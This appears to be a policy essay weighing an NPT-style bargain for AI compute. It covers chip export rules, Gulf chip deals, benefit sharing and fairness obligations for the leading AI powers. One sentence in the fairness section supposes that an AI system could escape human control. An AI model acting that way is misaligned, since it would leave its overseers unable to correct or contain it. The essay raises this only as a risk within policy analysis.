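China's conduct fits the role of a restrained state least well. It is building its own chip industry and claims equal rights in its official texts, and its latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A government with those aims might buy chips, but it is unlikely to promise to stay behind in return for them.

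China's stated aims are closest to equality under UN rules. But it has shown little interest in equal limits, and the common rules it has accepted so far cover only the use of AI in military decisions.

American chip controls are meant to exclude China from the most advanced AI, but in the dialogue Washington treats China as a fellow power. Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and neither asks the other to stop building frontier systems. Trump's opposition to international regulation makes mutual limits unlikely for now.

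China already has much of what a treaty would give it as a recognized power. It builds advanced AI systems, Washington consults it about their dangers, and both governments want to keep the strongest models from terrorists. But unlike the United States and the Soviet Union, Washington and Beijing have not agreed on what they would forbid other countries to build, or promised to enforce those rules on their own friends.

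## What other states would receive and be owed

Most countries that joined the nuclear treaty without a bomb had never been close to building one. Many members of a chip agreement would likewise never have been close to developing frontier AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, name the United States and China as the main countries with frontier developers, and write that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to reach the frontier too.

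A country with no such company gives up little today by promising not to build frontier AI, so suppliers have little reason to offer much in return. They would still want the promise, because a country with cheap electricity and lax rules could host foreign developers, and one that cannot build a dangerous model now may be able to in a few years as algorithms improve.

### Chips, models, help and income

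Leading AI states could share four things: chips, the use of finished models, technical help and income.

Chips come closest to what Article IV covers, because a country that owns them can train its own models, for instance in languages that the large developers neglect. As with reactors, most of the benefit would come from permission to buy. The IAEA's entire technical assistance for 2024, $156 million, would pay for about 5,000 H100s at 2025 prices, which is not many for the whole world. Dennis and colleagues suggest stretching such money by pooling chips, as European states pool equipment at the physics laboratory CERN, or by subsidizing rented computing. A provider can withdraw rented computing at any time, which makes it safer than selling chips for a supplier who fears a breach, but less attractive to a buyer than owning them.

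Access to models is cheaper to share and harder to misuse, since the developer keeps the weights and can refuse dangerous requests. But much of this access needs no treaty, because by January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy among the main objections to benefit sharing. An agreement would have to offer models that the market does not, such as the strongest systems, whose users the US government now selects through export controls. Defensive tools would be a good candidate, since a model that finds and repairs flaws in a hospital's software protects the country that receives it, as well as others that could be hit by attacks spreading across borders.

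Technical help most resembles the IAEA's own work. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries, less than the agency spends on assistance in a year. Some of this help would benefit the recognized powers, because trained people can leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. A right to import chips is also of little use to a country without reliable power or internet connections. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 per cent of people were online in 2023.

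Other states could receive a share of the income from AI, which has no counterpart in Article IV. Governments could pass on part of the tax they collect from AI companies, or the companies could pay into a global fund. Money carries fewer security risks than chips and reaches people who will never train a model. However, it leaves the recipient dependent on foreign AI, and the payer can stop paying once it no longer fears the recipient.

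Dennis and colleagues warn that conditions on sharing could stop a country from developing its own technology, and their first example is a ban on building competing models. A country that received chips in exchange for not building frontier systems would be accepting that ban. The nuclear treaty allowed a country to renounce the bomb and still build its own nuclear industry. A restrained party in AI might get richer from what it received, but it would give up part of the industry it hoped to build.

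### The Diffusion Rule

The United States has tried to set terms for worldwide access to AI chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, and adversaries such as China could buy almost nothing. The countries in between, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, faced caps on their purchases.

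The middle tier had several limits:

- A country could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts this to roughly 50,000 H100s. The cap could double if the country reached an agreement with Washington.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.
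- A company from the middle tier could apply for approved status, which gave it a separate allowance in each country where it operated. The allowance rose from 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.
- American cloud companies with general approval had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

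The conditions for approved status were mostly about security. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists checks on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. Companies also had to give assurances that they would not use the chips for human rights violations such as mass surveillance (Winter-Levy, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, 2025). None of these conditions gave a country more chips for promising not to build frontier AI.

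However, the caps did hold countries back. Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs* describes the company limits as a way to keep the middle tier at least twelve months behind what the most advanced models required. Large training runs were still possible. A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s in one cluster, at 40 per cent utilisation, could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The rule therefore set how far countries would trail a leader that was bound to advance, without limiting what they could build. It was also one-sided. Non-nuclear-weapon states sign a treaty and can hold the other parties to their promises, but middle-tier countries had no agreement under which they were owed anything.

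Many buyers and sellers disliked the arrangement. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied against it, arguing that countries facing caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. Washington placed India and many NATO members in the middle tier, below Japan and Britain. Rhodium Group infers that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. If that is right, middle-tier governments had good reason to resent the caps.

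In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the caps never had a real test. The November 2026 rule on rented chips formally rescinded it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though people often call the 2025 announcement its repeal.

### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf states have negotiated their access separately. From 2023 exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, because Washington worried about both countries' ties to China. After months of talks, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment, and partnered with Microsoft. In return it got Nvidia chips, and it remained free to build the best models it could. Winter-Levy reports that the Biden administration valued the deal for drawing the UAE away from China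 and for the security practices it brought.

Under President Trump, the United States also began to seek investment in return for access to chips. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. That November, Washington attached security and reporting requirements when it authorized the GB300 sales to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain.

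A draft American rule from March 2026 would have turned this into a general policy. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* reports that orders of 200,000 GB300-class chips or more would have required direct investment in American data centres and possibly on-site inspections. It adds that a deal with the UAE had used the same basic terms. Washington was therefore prepared to ask for a kind of access that an AI treaty would also need. But the inspections would have been meant to prevent diversion of the chips, and a buyer could have passed every one while training a frontier model.

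The rule Washington adopted in November 2026 focuses on diversion. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, The Vanguard USA reports. A Brazilian company therefore has to show where its chips will go and who will use them, regardless of what it plans to build.

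### The American export programme

In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote American AI abroad. The programme is meant to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries (Federal Register, 2025). Officials choose groups of companies that can supply everything from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. The government then recommends their packages to foreign buyers, and may also speed up export licences and help to find finance.

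The terms in the Federal Register (2026) apply mostly to sellers. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, Americans should normally own most of the company behind the model, and no group may include a Chinese firm. The terms include no limits on buyers' AI development. The notice even allows an exception for "National Champion Enterprises", foreign companies that supply the main hardware or the model in a package for their own country, so an Indian company could provide the model in a package sold in India.

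The government now calls the programme American SI Exports, for "super intelligence". Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* describes the programme as a purely promotional alternative to the Diffusion Rule, and explains that selling complete packages encourages buyers of American chips to run American models on them.

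| Arrangement | What buyers could get | What Washington wanted in return | Promise to limit AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | About 50,000 H100s per middle-tier country, and more for approved companies | Security against diversion, and respect for human rights | None, though the caps would have kept buyers behind |
| G42's deal under Biden | Nvidia chips and a partnership with Microsoft | Alignment: a break with Huawei and Chinese firms | None |
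| Gulf agreements under Trump | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | Investment, security and reporting | None |
| American export programme | Packages of American chips, models and software | Alignment: American technology in place of Chinese | None |

Only a promise to limit AI development would match the exchange in the nuclear treaty. These arrangements do show that governments and companies will change their behaviour to get chips. G42, for example, gave up profitable holdings and replaced working equipment. But Washington has used that willingness for other purposes, and a future agreement to limit AI development would have to compete with those purposes. A buyer that has already offered investment and loyalty in exchange for chips may not see why it should also accept limits.

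### The fairness objection

Any agreement with recognized powers would also face the oldest complaint against the nuclear treaty, that it divides states permanently and places the heaviest obligations on those without the bomb. Article VI was supposed to make this tolerable, because the nuclear-weapon states would eventually disarm. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the article obliges states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The nuclear-weapon states cite the reductions as progress, while critics reply that none of the five has set a date for disarming completely.

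In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

Defenders of the NPT answer that its members would still rather have the treaty than not. They agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, and only North Korea has left. The states that joined the ban treaty stayed in the NPT. Most governments seem to think that an unfair treaty can be worth keeping if it stops a neighbour from building a bomb. But their membership does not prove that they are content, since leaving would arouse suspicion.

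This reply would be weaker for AI. Few countries have a neighbour that could build frontier AI, so they would gain less from restraint in their own region. If the main danger is a system that escapes human control, most of the risk comes from the recognized powers, and a state that accepted restraint would remain exposed to it even if every other such state complied. The nuclear treaty has survived decades of argument over Article VI because its members also benefit from their neighbours' restraint. An AI agreement modelled on it would depend much more on what the recognized powers did.

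### What the recognized powers would owe

The most direct counterpart of Article VI would be a limit on the recognized powers' own development. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 3,125 times larger after five years, while a restrained party stayed under a fixed threshold. If the recognized powers agreed to no more than double their largest run each year, the increase over the same period would be at most 32-fold. The restrained party would still fall behind, but more slowly, and everyone would have more time to learn whether the new systems were safe. A numerical limit would also be easier to enforce than Article VI, which sets no numerical target.

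The recognized powers are unlikely to offer such a limit to please countries with little leverage. The United States and China would accept one mainly to slow each other down, and other states would then benefit without having bargained for it. If the two did not agree to a limit, a promise to the restrained parties would be unlikely to hold them back.

Inspection might be easier to get. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, since the nuclear-weapon states would be exempt. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and all five nuclear-weapon states later made voluntary offers. The agency inspects few of these sites, since diverting material to weapons would hardly matter in a country that already has the bomb. Inspecting a recognized power's data centres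 would be much more useful, because it could show whether developers were following the agreed safety rules in the places where an accident would be most serious. A recognized power would probably exclude its military sites, though, which would leave a large gap.

A third possibility is for the agreement to expire unless its members renew it. The nuclear treaty's original term of twenty-five years would be far too long for AI, because a compute threshold may become useless within six years. With a three-year term, the restrained parties could refuse to renew unless the recognized powers had kept their commitments. The non-nuclear-weapon states gave up that leverage in 1995, when the treaty was extended indefinitely.

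If the agreement had a short term, a party that expected the others to leave would have reason to cheat first as the end approached, and a leader that had pulled far ahead might be glad to let the agreement lapse. A safer version would stay in force but automatically raise the restrained parties' limits if a recognized power exceeded its own. This would punish the power that broke its limit, but it would also allow more countries to train larger models when the agreement was already failing.

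The recognized powers would also have to guarantee the access they offer. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits may be worse off than before if the provider withdraws them. Because nuclear buyers had several suppliers, they could tolerate a supplier's freedom to refuse a sale, but chip buyers would need a guaranteed allowance. A reserve like the IAEA's fuel bank would not be a substitute, because chips, unlike stored uranium, become outdated within a few years.

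### The United Arab Emirates as a test

The UAE has accepted a nuclear bargain of this kind. It renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, and has since built four power reactors with a South Korean company. The agreement lets it ask for new terms if Washington offers a better deal to another country in the Middle East. If any state with serious AI ambitions would accept a similar bargain over compute, it could well be the UAE.

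How much the UAE would give up depends on the threshold. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have prevented the Emirati model Falcon 180B from being trained, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would not have stopped any run the country is known to have made. But G42's allowance of GB300s would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so even at the higher threshold the UAE would be giving up something it could soon do. It would also lose the chance to rent its data centres to foreign companies for frontier training, unless the agreement made an exception.

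In return the UAE would receive chips, which it already gets. The exchange would have to improve on its present terms by offering more chips, fewer demands for investment or a supply that did not depend on who was the US president. A more dependable supply could be valuable, because between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States published one worldwide system of chip controls, declined to enforce it, drafted another and adopted a third. The UAE might give up something for a ten-year guarantee if it believed the United States would honor it.

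Open-weight models reduce what the UAE needs from an agreement. It can download the best of them, adapt them to Arabic and run them on chips it already owns. These models lag the leading ones by about four months, which hardly matters to most hospitals and ministries. But an effective agreement would probably require the recognized powers to stop publishing their strongest models, which would weaken this alternative. Emirati officials would be bound to notice that the exchange had become worth more to them partly because the agreement had removed a free substitute.

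Chinese chips are a weaker alternative to American ones for now. In January 2025 Winter-Levy found no sign that Huawei had equipped a data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. By November 2026 the company was expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, but China still made far fewer AI chips than its own developers wanted. The UAE therefore cannot count on replacing a large American order with a Chinese one. It can still use the possibility in negotiations, and G42's first deal suggests that this works.

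The UAE would have little reason to accept the exchange under present terms. It can get American chips by investing in the United States and keeping its distance from Huawei, and it can still train whatever it likes. It might accept if Washington refused to sell large numbers of chips to any country that had not agreed to restraint. But the United States would then have to turn down Emirati money and risk pushing a partner towards China, to secure a promise it has not yet asked any buyer to make.
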